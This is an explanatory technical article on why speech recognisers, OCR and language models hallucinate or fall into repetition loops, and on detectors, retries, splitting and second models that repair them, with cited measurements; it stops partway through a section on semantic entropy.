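# Using a second model to repair hallucinations and repetition loops in generated text

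## What hallucinations and repetition loops are, and what a second model is asked to do

Text generators such as speech recognisers, translation systems and chatbots often make small mistakes, and occasionally they fail outright. They may hallucinate, producing fluent content that has no basis in their input, or get stuck in a repetition loop, repeating one word or sentence until they reach their length limit. One remedy is to leave the generator unchanged and add a second model, sometimes called a safety net, that repairs or replaces the bad outputs before anyone uses them.

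Speech recognition offers the clearest cases, because the text can be checked against the recording. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 301,317 recordings that contained only animal noises, background sounds, white noise or silence. The correct transcript of each is empty, but Whisper produced words for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of the invented transcripts read "thank you", a tenth read "thanks for watching", and some credited the subtitles to a captioning community, probably because Whisper's training data included captioned videos.

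*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in a collection of recorded speech and had the model Whisper-small transcribe it. The model inserted 51,797 words that were not in the reference transcripts. Repetition loops accounted for 86% of these words, with the same phrase recurring hundreds of times.

### How a loop feeds itself

Whisper and chatbots produce text in the same way, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source $s$ and all the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special end marker or hits the length limit. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of single steps:

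$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid s)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\,s).$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable token. Each step depends on both the source and the text so far. When the source carries little evidence, as with silent audio, the text so far and the patterns of the training data determine what comes next, and the result is fluent text that the source doesn't support. Because each output token becomes input for the next step, an early error can also keep producing further errors.

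In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition makes further repetition more likely, a feedback that Holtzman and colleagues had already noticed in individual cases. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", and then kept adding copies of the sentence. They tested a model of 750 million parameters on 1,000 sentences from each of three collections, repeating every sentence 100 times. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies the probability rose almost steadily, then levelled off near a ceiling. Even strings of random words showed the effect, but it was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding produces. Xu and colleagues named this the self-reinforcement effect. It makes a loop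 harder to escape because each repeat lowers the chance that the software will pick a different token.

Work from 2026 locates the effect inside the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, studied long outputs and looked at attention, the operation that weighs earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. In a loop, some of the attention concentrates on the most recent, repetitive stretch of text. Suppose the text repeats every $P$ tokens. The model's internal vectors at step $t$ then nearly match those at step $t-P$. A widely used way of encoding position makes attention scores depend on positions only through the distance between two tokens, so the scores nearly match as well:

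$$s_{t,i}\approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}.$$

When a model applies nearly the same attention weights to nearly the same content, it produces the same next token. The cache that stores earlier computations fills with copies, and some memory-saving schemes make this worse because they keep whatever has received the most attention and discard the rest. On prompts built to provoke loops, two small models (Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B) looped in 93.5–100% of runs that had no guard against looping. That range measures how persistent provoked loops are, not how often loops occur in ordinary use. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports the same rise in attention to recent repeats in large reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering.

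None of this explains how a loop starts. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) treat self-reinforcement as a catalyst and look for the cause in imperfect learning. When the next useful step is hard to learn, training spreads its probability over many candidates. An easy step, such as restating a known fact, keeps its probability, so greedy decoding picks it. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, at low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family in 37%. In speech recognition, too, the text-generating part seems to be the cause. On the masked recordings in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, repetition made up less than 2% of the insertions from Wav2Vec2, a recogniser that has no language model.

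### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers several faults, and the instructions for a second model need to specify which to remove. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) divides hallucinations by their relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. The source neither supports nor refutes an extrinsic hallucination, which may even be true. For example, the summary might add that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article never mentions China.

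"Hallucination" can also mean output that is detached from its source altogether, which is how most translation researchers use the word. Transcribing silence as "Thanks for watching" is a hallucination in this sense. An ordinary mishearing, such as Barański and colleagues' example of "this guy" for "the sky", is not, because the error can be traced to the sound.

A chatbot answering a question from memory has no source to be faithful to, so the only standard left is whether the answer is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards down formally. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ a claim in the output. An output fails the test of faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support:

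$$\exists\, c:\ R\not\models c.$$

It fails the test of factual correctness only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is specific, checkable and false:

$$\exists\, c:\ R\models\neg c\ \ \lor\ \ \big(\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\,\text{true}(c)\big).$$

The two tests give different results when a reply adds true information to the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "Canberra, where the federal parliament sits", the first test flags the reply but the second does not. When Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic labels with human judgments of 900 answers, most errors made by labelling methods similar to the first test were false alarms.

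A hallucination is fluent output that its source does not support or, if there is no source, that is false. The right test depends on the job. A second model that corrects speech transcripts should remove anything that nobody said, even if it is true. The same rule would remove useful detail from a chatbot's correct answers. A hallucination may be a single wrong date, whereas a catastrophic failure is an output so bad that it is useless or misleading as a whole.

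Barański and colleagues count loops as a type of hallucination, and a loop generated over silence is both. The distinction is still useful because a loop is usually visible in the text itself, while detecting a convincing hallucination requires comparing the text with the source or the facts.

### From facts to inventions to repeats

Hallucinations and repetition loops may also be stages of one process. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) asked models to complete lists with more entries than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings (there are five), and labelled each entry as correct, invented or repeated. On 95 such lists, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct entries first, then invented ones, then repeated ones. This order held for every combination of model and dataset tested, far beyond what chance would produce ($p<10^{-8}$).

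The models were Pythia, its instruction-tuned relative Dolly, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all open models from 2023 and 2024. Several generations of models have followed, so the finding may not carry over unchanged. The tasks also tested recall of facts without a source text, so applying the result to transcripts or translations is an extrapolation.

In the same work, larger models repeated less and invented more, and raising a single model's sampling temperature had a similar effect. Suppressing loops inside the generator can therefore replace an obvious failure with one that is harder to notice. If invented content also precedes loops elsewhere, the text just before a loop is suspect, and a second model that only trims the repeats may leave the inventions in place.

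### How often a current recogniser fails

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested five versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. Three are OpenAI releases, including turbo, a faster version of large-v3 with four decoder layers instead of thirty-two. The other two were adapted to Malay, and their training included non-speech audio to prevent hallucination. The table shows the share of clips for which each version produced words.

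| Version | Room tone (42 clips) | Music (600) | Other non-speech sound (1,168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% |
| Malay, from large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% |
| Malay, from turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% |

If any output counts, even a single full stop, the rate for all three OpenAI versions is 100% in every column. These rates are much higher than the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found for large-v3. The recordings and settings differ. Barański and colleagues fixed the language to English and kept most of Whisper's defaults, while Zolkepli used greedy decoding without a preset language and without retries at higher temperature. The room-tone column covers only 42 clips, so each clip changes its rate by 2.4 points.

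To measure repetition, Zolkepli built 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase recurs a known number of times, then divided the number of repeats in the transcript by the number in the audio. For large-v3, the 95th percentile of this ratio is 1.00, so at least 95% of its transcripts contain no surplus repeats. For turbo it is 18.3, so in the worst 5% of clips the transcript has at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording. The two Malay versions reach 55.0 and 73.3. They write little text on non-speech audio, but they also miss real speech. The one built on turbo recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

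### Why an average hides a rare failure

Large-v3 and turbo have the same word error rate, 3.5%, on LibriSpeech, a standard test of read English, although they differ widely in how much they repeat. Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If one transcript in a thousand were pure invention of about the right length, its own error rate would be 100%, but the average would rise only from 3.5% to 3.6%, which is easy to miss. Word error rate also doesn't distinguish an invented passage from the same number of scattered errors, a weakness that *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) pointed out. A test set without silent clips can't show whether a model writes text over silence.

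Long loops, by contrast, can greatly inflate the word error rate, because insertions have no upper limit and a single looping transcript can add hundreds of errors. When Zolkepli dropped the roughly 1% of clips with a run of six or more identical tokens, the word error rate of the turbo-based Malay version on real Malaysian speech fell from 60.7% to 33.9%. *asr_eval* (2026), a toolkit for scoring speech recognition, limits this effect by counting any run of more than four inserted words as four. An average can thus hide a dangerous invention and, on the same test, change by tens of points because of a few loops. This makes a second model hard to judge by its average error rate, since one that only deletes repeats could lower it sharply.

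### What the second model does, and what can come of it

The upstream model turns a source, such as an audio clip, a page image, a sentence to translate, or a reference document, into text. A detector, which may be a simple rule or another model, flags outputs that look faulty. The second model receives the flagged output, often together with the source, and produces the final output. Some systems have no detector and send every upstream output to the second model.

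The second model can edit the text, which makes it a corrector, or reject the output and leave nothing in its place. A fallback replaces the flagged output with another system's output for the same source. Re-decoding needs no second model, since it runs the upstream model again on the same source with other settings or in smaller pieces. A flag need not lead to any change. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system for machine-written optimisation models and their code. In that system, an alarm alone is never enough to justify an edit, and a proposed repair replaces the original only after passing further checks.

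Compare the output before and after the second model with what the source calls for, and one of four things has happened:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong before** | fixed | missed |
| **Right before** | rightly left alone | damaged |

"Missed" includes outputs that the second model changed without making them right. From the four counts come the two rates that matter most:

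$$\text{rescue rate}=\frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{fixed}+\text{missed}},\qquad \text{regression rate}=\frac{\text{damaged}}{\text{damaged}+\text{left alone}}.$$

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calls the same quantities the correction and corruption rates and shows how they combine. If a share $p$ of the outputs was right to begin with, the share of right outputs changes by

$$\Delta=(1-p)\cdot\text{rescue}-p\cdot\text{regression}.$$

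Take 1,000 transcripts of which 950 are right. A corrector that rescues 60% of the bad ones fixes 30. If it also spoils 4% of the good ones, it damages 38, and the collection ends up worse than before. With a starting point this high, even a perfect rescue rate cannot make up for a regression rate above 1 in 19. This is the usual position of a safety net, since catastrophic failures are rare in most collections. (The sum does treat all errors alike. Someone who would accept several small blemishes to avoid one fabricated sentence needs a stricter definition of "wrong", or weights.)

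Using a second model has lowered accuracy in some real systems and raised it in others. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its own 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. The system of Wu and colleagues also started with many wrong outputs. With their simplest generator, the share of correct outputs rose from 44.8% to 64.9%, with a rescue rate of 36.9% and a regression rate of 0.6%. The detector had flagged 94.1% of the wrong outputs, so most of those left uncorrected were missed during repair.

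All of these figures are valid only if someone has checked "right" against the content the source calls for. A cosmetic repair removes the visible symptom without restoring that content. Suppose a speaker says two sentences and the recogniser repeats the first until it reaches the length limit. Deleting the extra copies produces a clean transcript, but the second sentence is still missing. This would count as fixed if we only counted the remaining loops, and as a failure if we compared the transcript with the recording. If the recording were silent, deleting all the text would be a complete repair.

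## Catching and repairing a repetition loop

A repetition loop is visible in the text, so simple tests can catch many loops without a second model. These tests can count repeated phrases, check how well the text compresses, or use the output's length or the scores the model computed while writing. Choruses and tables can set off false alarms, and some loops look too much like ordinary text for these tests to catch.

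### Counting repeated phrases

In translation the source is also a text, so a detector can check whether the output repeats itself more than the source does. Let $c_4$ be the number of times the most frequent sequence of four words occurs in a text. A common rule flags a translation $y$ of a source $s$ if

$$c_4(y)-c_4(s)\ge 2.$$

Suppose a German sentence means "The night train leaves at six", and the translation reads "the night train leaves at six the night train leaves at six the night train leaves at six". The sequence "the night train leaves" occurs three times, while no four-word sequence in the German occurs more than once, so the excess is 2 and the rule flags the translation. If the translation repeated the sentence only twice, the excess would be 1 and it would pass.

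Shorter phrases must repeat more times before the rule flags them. "At six at six at six" contains the four-word sequence "at six at six" only twice, so a two-word phrase has to appear four times in a row, and a single word six times.

For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), professional translators labelled 3,415 outputs of a German–English translation system. The rule, limited to the 1% of translations with the lowest quality scores, flagged 32 of them, all of which were loops. The translators found 86 loops in total, so the rule missed nearly two thirds. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) therefore uses the rule only to identify severe loops, not mild ones where one or two words recur. Researchers still use the rule on translations by large language models. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models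 with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) applied it with the same settings and classed 60–80% of the hallucinated translations as repetitive.

Comparing the number of repeats in the output with the number in the source keeps a detector from flagging legitimate repetition. If a song repeats its chorus four times, so should the translation, and the two counts cancel out. Audio clips and page images have no source text in which to count repeats, so detectors for speech and documents use a fixed limit instead. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) based its limit on an inspection of 100 utterances, which found up to five repeats of a five-word sequence in normal transcripts because some prompts for voice assistants repeat phrases on purpose. Mishra, Bolla and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, set the limit for a television captioning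 system at six repeats in a row, so that a speaker who says "no no no" doesn't trigger it.

Removing repeats that were actually spoken is also an error. The Malay version of Whisper built on turbo produced no text for 58% of Zolkepli's test clips with a known number of spoken repeats. A score that penalised only surplus repeats would have counted no errors in those blank transcripts.

Tables can also cause false alarms. vLLM's guide *DeepSeek OCR 2* explains how to run a page-reading model from DeepSeek on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It sets up a filter against repeated sequences of 30 tokens within a 90-token window, but exempts the tags that open and close a table cell. Without that exemption, a long run of empty cells would look like a loop. DeepSeek's instructions for the previous version use the same kind of filter.

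### Compressing the text

Compression programs such as gzip shorten a text by replacing repeated stretches with references to an earlier copy. A text's compression ratio is its original size divided by its compressed size, and it rises as the text becomes more repetitive. In *Collapse, Not Complexity*, Lin and Du (2026) measured a median ratio of 70 for looping transcriptions of document pages and about 2 for normal ones.

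Whisper has used this test since its release. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, treats a ratio above 2.4 as a sign of failure. Production systems often run Whisper on other software, and Zolkepli points out that vLLM has no setting for this threshold. Anyone who wants the test in vLLM has to add it as a separate step.

The compression ratio works well when a loop fills most of the output, but it can miss a short loop at the end of a long text. Suppose 900 bytes of healthy text compress to 450, and a loop adds 100 bytes that compress to 10. The ratio rises only from 2.0 to about 2.2, so the test misses the loop. Correct output can also exceed the threshold if the source is a sparse table or a song with a long chorus, because the test measures repetition without comparing the output with the source.

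### Length and a missing stop signal

A looping model usually runs to its length limit without producing an end marker, the signal to stop. Serving software typically records why each run ended and how many tokens it produced, so you can check for this without reading the text.

A dense page may legitimately need many tokens, so *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as degenerate only if it reaches the token limit and also contains repeated phrases. On 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, they found such outputs for 1.4% of pages with olmOCR-2-7B, 5.7% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 22.0% with DeepSeek-OCR. These loops take a lot of processing time, even if someone discards the outputs afterwards. Cardoso and colleagues estimate that, in some scenarios, replacing them with requests of average length would cut total processing time by more than 42%.

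A token limit that is too generous leaves room for long loops. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) reports this problem in recordings of people with dysarthria, a motor disorder that impairs speech. The clips averaged 2.4 seconds, but Whisper-small was allowed 200 tokens for each. Its character error rate was 103.6%; the rate can exceed 100% because surplus characters count as errors. The researchers lowered it by 26 points by scaling the limit to each clip's length, blocking repeated three-token sequences and having the software compare several candidate transcripts. Some clips lasted more than 18 seconds, so a low fixed limit would have cut off their endings.

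### Using the model's scores

A detector from 2023, for a model that converts scientific papers to markup, uses the raw scores, or logits, from which a model computes its probabilities. Let $\ell_i$ be the highest logit at step $i$. In a loop these values settle into a regular pattern, so their variance stops changing much. The detector computes the variance within a sliding window of about 15 tokens, and then the variance of those values from each position to the end $S$:

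$$v_x=\mathrm{Var}(\ell_x,\dots,\ell_{x+15}),\qquad w_x=\mathrm{Var}(v_x,\dots,v_S).$$

If $w_x$ falls below 6.75 and stays there, the detector reports a loop. To stop a loop while the model is still writing, the detector checks only the last 200 tokens and halves the threshold. The method can catch loops whose wording varies, such as when the model alternates between two sentences, changing a few words each time. However, it needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide. A threshold chosen for one model also may not suit another.

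Later detectors use more of a model's internal activity and try to detect a loop before the first repeat. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) describes one from 2025 that caught 64–76% of loops early, typically by more than a thousand tokens, but also flagged 24–34% of healthy outputs. The test sets contained equal numbers of loops and healthy outputs, whereas loops are much rarer in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 outputs loop, a detector at the lower end of both ranges would catch 64 loops and raise 2,376 false alarms, so stopping every flagged run would waste more good work than the loops do.

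### Lists that converge on one answer

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, with prompts that ask for long factual lists. They distinguish tight loops, in which the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches the output limit, from soft loops, in which the list continues but its entries converge on one answer. When asked for all 88 constellations, the E2B model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. With its reasoning mode off, it looped in seven of eight runs on this prompt.

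The four-word rule misses a numbered soft loop if numbers count as words, because the numbers change with each repetition. For example, "48. Volans 49. Volans" differs from "49. Volans 50. Volans". Checking for a missing stop signal doesn't reliably catch loops either. In a further test of E2B without reasoning, six of 48 answers looped but 46 ended normally, so at least four of the looping answers ended with a stop signal.

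Lazaridis and colleagues use a separate rule for each kind of loop. A tight loop is a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. A soft loop is four or more consecutive lines that are identical after list markers are removed and differences in capitals and spacing are ignored. To test these rules, human reviewers labelled 81 outputs without knowing the detector's results. The reviewers found repetition in 44 outputs, and the detector had flagged 36 of them. It had also flagged five outputs that the reviewers did not consider repetitive. Four of these contained lines that were empty after the clean-up and therefore counted as identical. The eight repetitive outputs that the detector missed all contained long blocks that exceeded 40 tokens or varied from one repeat to the next.

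People don't always agree on what counts as a loop. The reviewers' first judgments differed on 12 of the 81 outputs. The sample deliberately mixed flagged and unflagged outputs, so the error rates would differ in ordinary use.

With a longer token limit, the two largest Gemma models often failed in a way that neither rule reliably catches. They kept generating corrections to the same uncertain fact, such as the title of a television episode, and statements that they would start over, in different words each time. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping and think the models may lack the information. If so, suppressing the repetition can't produce a correct list.

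### Running the generator again

Once a detector has flagged an output, the simplest repair is to run the upstream model again, but something has to change. With greedy decoding, the same model with the same source and settings computes the same probabilities, picks the same tokens and enters the same loop. Lin and Du note that a second run of a failed page reproduces the first byte for byte. Sampling with a fixed random seed has the same problem. (A change of software can be enough to break a loop. Two of eight loops from the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model disappeared when Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the runs in a different program.)

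Retries usually use a higher temperature. Whisper starts at temperature 0 and raises it in steps of 0.2, up to 1.0, as long as the compression ratio is above 2.4 or the average log-probability per token is below −1. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for converting PDF pages to text and reports that loops became less likely as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.8. The prompt also includes text fragments from the PDF file, and each retry draws a new selection, so the input changes too. If a page keeps failing, the system uses the text stored in the PDF file instead. That text can't contain a generation loop, but a scanned page may not have any.

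Higher temperature carries the risk that Ivgi and colleagues found in their list experiments: fewer repeats but more inventions.

Another option is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested one on long generated texts. At temperature 1, the penalty reduced the share of looping outputs from 95–100% to 27–38% and made the texts more varied, but judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points.

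A penalty can also damage text that has to repeat itself, such as program code. When Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong penalty to the Gemma model E4B, 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit, and the code became increasingly broken. In one attempt, the model had already used the standard command for printing a line, so the penalty made it switch to a similar command that doesn't exist. A weaker penalty left the code intact.

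An output without a loop can still be incomplete. Lazaridis and colleagues also trained a Qwen model to avoid loops. Before the training, a detector flagged loops in 181 of the model's answers to 400 prompts. Afterwards it flagged none, but the model's answers to 113 of those 181 prompts still ran to the token limit without finishing.

### Splitting a page into pieces

Lin and Du instead tested giving the model less of the source at a time. They used a 4-billion-parameter model that converts images of document pages into formatted text. Such models often have an optional reasoning mode, which vendors recommend for complex pages. Lin and Du ran 180 pages through the model twice, once with reasoning and once without, and scored each result out of 100 for text, tables and formulas. They called a page collapsed if the run without reasoning scored below 70, and healthy if it scored at least 90.

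Eighteen pages collapsed in the ordinary run, and 15 of these also collapsed in reasoning mode. The pages that collapsed in both modes had slightly simpler layouts than the healthy ones by the study's measure, but used about 19 times as many tokens. When Lin and Du doubled the limit to 32,768 tokens for ten pages, six reached the limit again and all ten outputs were repetitive.

The detector flags a page if the model never produced a stop signal or if it generated at least 8,000 tokens, about half the normal limit. The table shows how other thresholds would have performed on the 180 pages.

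| Trigger | Pages flagged | Of these, collapsed | Of these, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop signal | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| At least 16,000 tokens | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| At least 8,000 tokens | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| At least 4,000 tokens | 12 | 11 | 0 |

The chosen threshold caught 10 of the 18 collapses without flagging a healthy page. Lowering it would have caught one more, but no such threshold can catch every collapse, because the model sometimes stops after writing almost nothing.

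To repair a flagged page, the software splits it into regions along its blank gaps. The same model reads each region in its ordinary mode, and the software joins the results in reading order. If the software finds fewer than two regions, it keeps the original output.

This raised the average score for all 180 pages from 91.77 to 93.17, a gain of 1.40 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.16). It used 13% more tokens and 31% more time. Re-running the flagged pages in reasoning mode gained only 0.17 points and used 66% more tokens. Two of the ten flagged pages were not repaired because the loop came from a single dense block of text with no gap to cut along.

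Lin and Du had developed the method on these pages, so they froze all its settings and tested it on the benchmark's remaining 1,175 pages. The average score rose by 2.41 points (interval 1.64 to 3.46), from 88.05 to 90.46. The detector flagged 92 pages, including 89 of the 126 collapsed pages and one of the 946 healthy pages. Of the flagged pages, 69 improved by more than a point, 57 of them by more than 50 points. Another 21 did not change, and two got worse. One of those two was the healthy page, an exam paper that had needed 8,810 tokens. Its score fell from 95.7 to 84.5.

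Some of the 1,175 pages came from documents that also appeared in the first sample. Leaving those documents out raised the gain to 3.35 points, so the overlap doesn't explain the result. But newspapers account for much of the effect, and without them the gain was 1.02 points. The method also helped two other models on the first 180 pages, by 1.14 and 0.70 points.

These gains depend on the detector. When Lin and Du split all 180 pages, the average score fell by 15.41 points, to 76.36. Splitting harmed tables most, because it separated cells that belonged together. It made 35 healthy pages worse and helped only five. Splitting is therefore a good repair only for pages that have already failed, since there is little left to lose.

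### Retrying and splitting television captions

CAST, the captioning system that Mishra and colleagues built at Warner Bros. Discovery, applies the same idea to speech. It has been in production since late August 2026. The system isolates the voices in a programme, finds the segments with speech and transcribes most of them with Whisper large-v3. It sends songs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an instruction to transcribe every repetition the singer performs, so that the transcript keeps repeated choruses.

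The loop detector looks for a phrase of up to 15 words that occurs at least six times in a row, or a single character that occurs at least five times. Longer runs need a further sign of trouble, for example that the repeats make up at least 70% of the transcript. Loops often arise when a segment contains silence that the system has mistaken for speech. Simply cutting out everything that looks like silence would also remove faint dialogue, so CAST goes back to the audio and repairs a flagged segment in steps:

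1. Whisper transcribes the whole segment again, with temperatures from 0 up to 1.0.
2. If the loop survives, the software estimates where it began and splits the audio there. If either half still loops, it tries other split points, moving back from the end one second at a time, until both halves are clean.
3. If only the last second still loops, the system keeps the clean text before it.
4. If no split works, the system keeps the original transcript.

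The last step leaves a visible loop in the captions but ensures that a failed repair never deletes words. This is sensible here because human editors check the captions, and they can delete surplus words on sight but have to listen to the recording to recover missing ones. A system whose output goes straight to readers might do better to withhold the segment.

Mishra and colleagues ran CAST on 100 programmes, about 60 hours in total. The detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, or 0.61%. For 37 of them, the first retry produced text that passed the detector. The other 18 went to the split search, which tried 156 split points altogether and up to 29 for a single segment.

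These numbers show how often each step ran, but not how many transcripts were correct afterwards. The detector that flagged the segments also checked the retries, so fluent but invented text would have passed as easily as a correct transcript. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent labels for speech or hallucinations in this run, so they can't say how many loops the detector missed or how many false alarms it raised.

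The researchers compared the whole CAST system with WhisperX, the captioning software it replaced. CAST lowered the word error rate from 6.99% to 5.36%, and on a subset of 35 programmes it reduced editing time from 254 to 222 minutes per hour of television. But CAST also changed how the audio is segmented and how songs are handled. The researchers say they haven't tested the system with and without the repair step, so nobody knows how much that step contributed to the improvement. Its contribution is probably small, since it affects fewer than one segment in a hundred.

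### What a second model would have to add

Both systems repair or at least remove most of their loops with the model they already have. A second model therefore has to do better than a retry and a split, not just better than no repair. It also needs extra memory, computing time and maintenance, and it can damage outputs that were fine.

A second model can help most with sources on which the upstream model keeps failing. Reasoning mode fixed only three of Lin and Du's 18 collapsed pages, which suggests that changing the same model's settings often isn't enough. A model from another family may not fail on the same pages, but it would need the original page or recording as input, because the looping text doesn't contain what should have come next. When the upstream model lacks a fact, as may be the case with the Gemma lists, the second model must have that fact or be able to look it up.

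There may not be many such cases. In Lin and Du's larger test, splitting failed to improve 23 of the 92 flagged pages, which is 2% of the collection. A second model could also improve pages that splitting repaired only in part. The detector missed another 37 collapsed pages. A second model that receives only flagged pages would not receive them, so a better detector would help more with those pages than a better corrector.

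In CAST, 18 segments in 60 hours of television reached the split search, about one every three and a half hours. A second model might also help with some of the 37 segments that passed after a retry, if their new transcripts are wrong. To find out, someone would have to compare those transcripts with the audio.

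## Catching and repairing hallucinated content

A hallucination can look like any other sentence. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* includes a German travel text that invites guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view, which the translation system turned into "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The English is fluent and repeats nothing, so none of the tests for loops would flag it. To catch it, a detector needs the source, outside evidence or other outputs to compare it with. If none of these is available, the detector can use the probabilities the upstream model computed while generating the text.

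### The upstream model's own probability

Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities over the $L$ tokens of an output $y$ costs almost nothing extra:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log p(y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1},s).$$

A low average means that the model gave its own words little probability. Whisper's retry rule uses the same average.

On the translations that professionals labelled for *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, the probability score found more hallucinations than any other detector that works without a reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, a model that rates a translation using a correct one as a reference. COMET-QE, the version without a reference, gave low scores to bad translations in general but didn't score hallucinations lower than less serious errors. Flagging only translations that both COMET-QE and the probability score rated badly would have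 missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that the probability score caught.

### Similarity between output and source

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same translations to test signals that relate the output to its source. One of them, ALTI, looks inside the translation model and estimates how much the source, as opposed to the text so far, contributes to each output token. LaBSE is a separate model that turns sentences in many languages into vectors, with similar vectors for similar meanings. If $u$ is the vector of the source and $v$ that of the translation, their similarity is

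$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Another model estimates the probability that the source implies the translation and the probability that the translation implies the source. The entailment score is the product of the two.

The table compares these signals on all hallucinations and on fully detached ones, which have nothing to do with the source. AUC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores worse than a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing would give 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

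| Signal | AUC, all | Precision, all | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9% | 93.5 | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI) | 84.9 | 12.5% | 98.7 | 67.4% |
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| Entailment in both directions | 90.9 | 24.1% | 98.7 | 60.4% |
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |

Comparing the output with its source worked best. But about three in four of the translations that LaBSE flagged were not hallucinations, even though hallucinations were far more common in this collection (roughly one in ten translations) than in ordinary output. Some of these false alarms had other errors, which a repair might also improve. The entailment score also caught many translations that left out part of the source, because an incomplete translation doesn't imply the whole original.

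Both teams then repaired bad translations by running the translation model ten more times with random parts of the network switched off and using a scoring model to pick the best result. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, this raised the share of correct translations among 200 flagged ones from 33% to 85%. The scoring model was COMET-QE, which worked well for this even though it was a poor detector. Dale and colleagues started with a harder set of 200 translations, of which 20% were correct and 55% were hallucinations. After they used LaBSE to pick new translations, 56% were correct and 16% were hallucinations. Most of these hallucinations were therefore unstable, and running the same model again often produced a correct translation.

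The translation model was small by today's standards. A large language model that answers from memory also has no source text to compare its answer with, and it can give a false answer a high probability. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tested several scores of this kind and found that they mostly show whether an answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded, and are much worse at showing whether it is right.

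### Agreement across samples and models

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023 that *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) builds on, draws $N$ answers and groups those with the same meaning into classes $C_1,\dots,C_K$. It then computes the entropy of the class sizes:

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|C_k|}{N}\log\frac{|C_k|}{N}.$$

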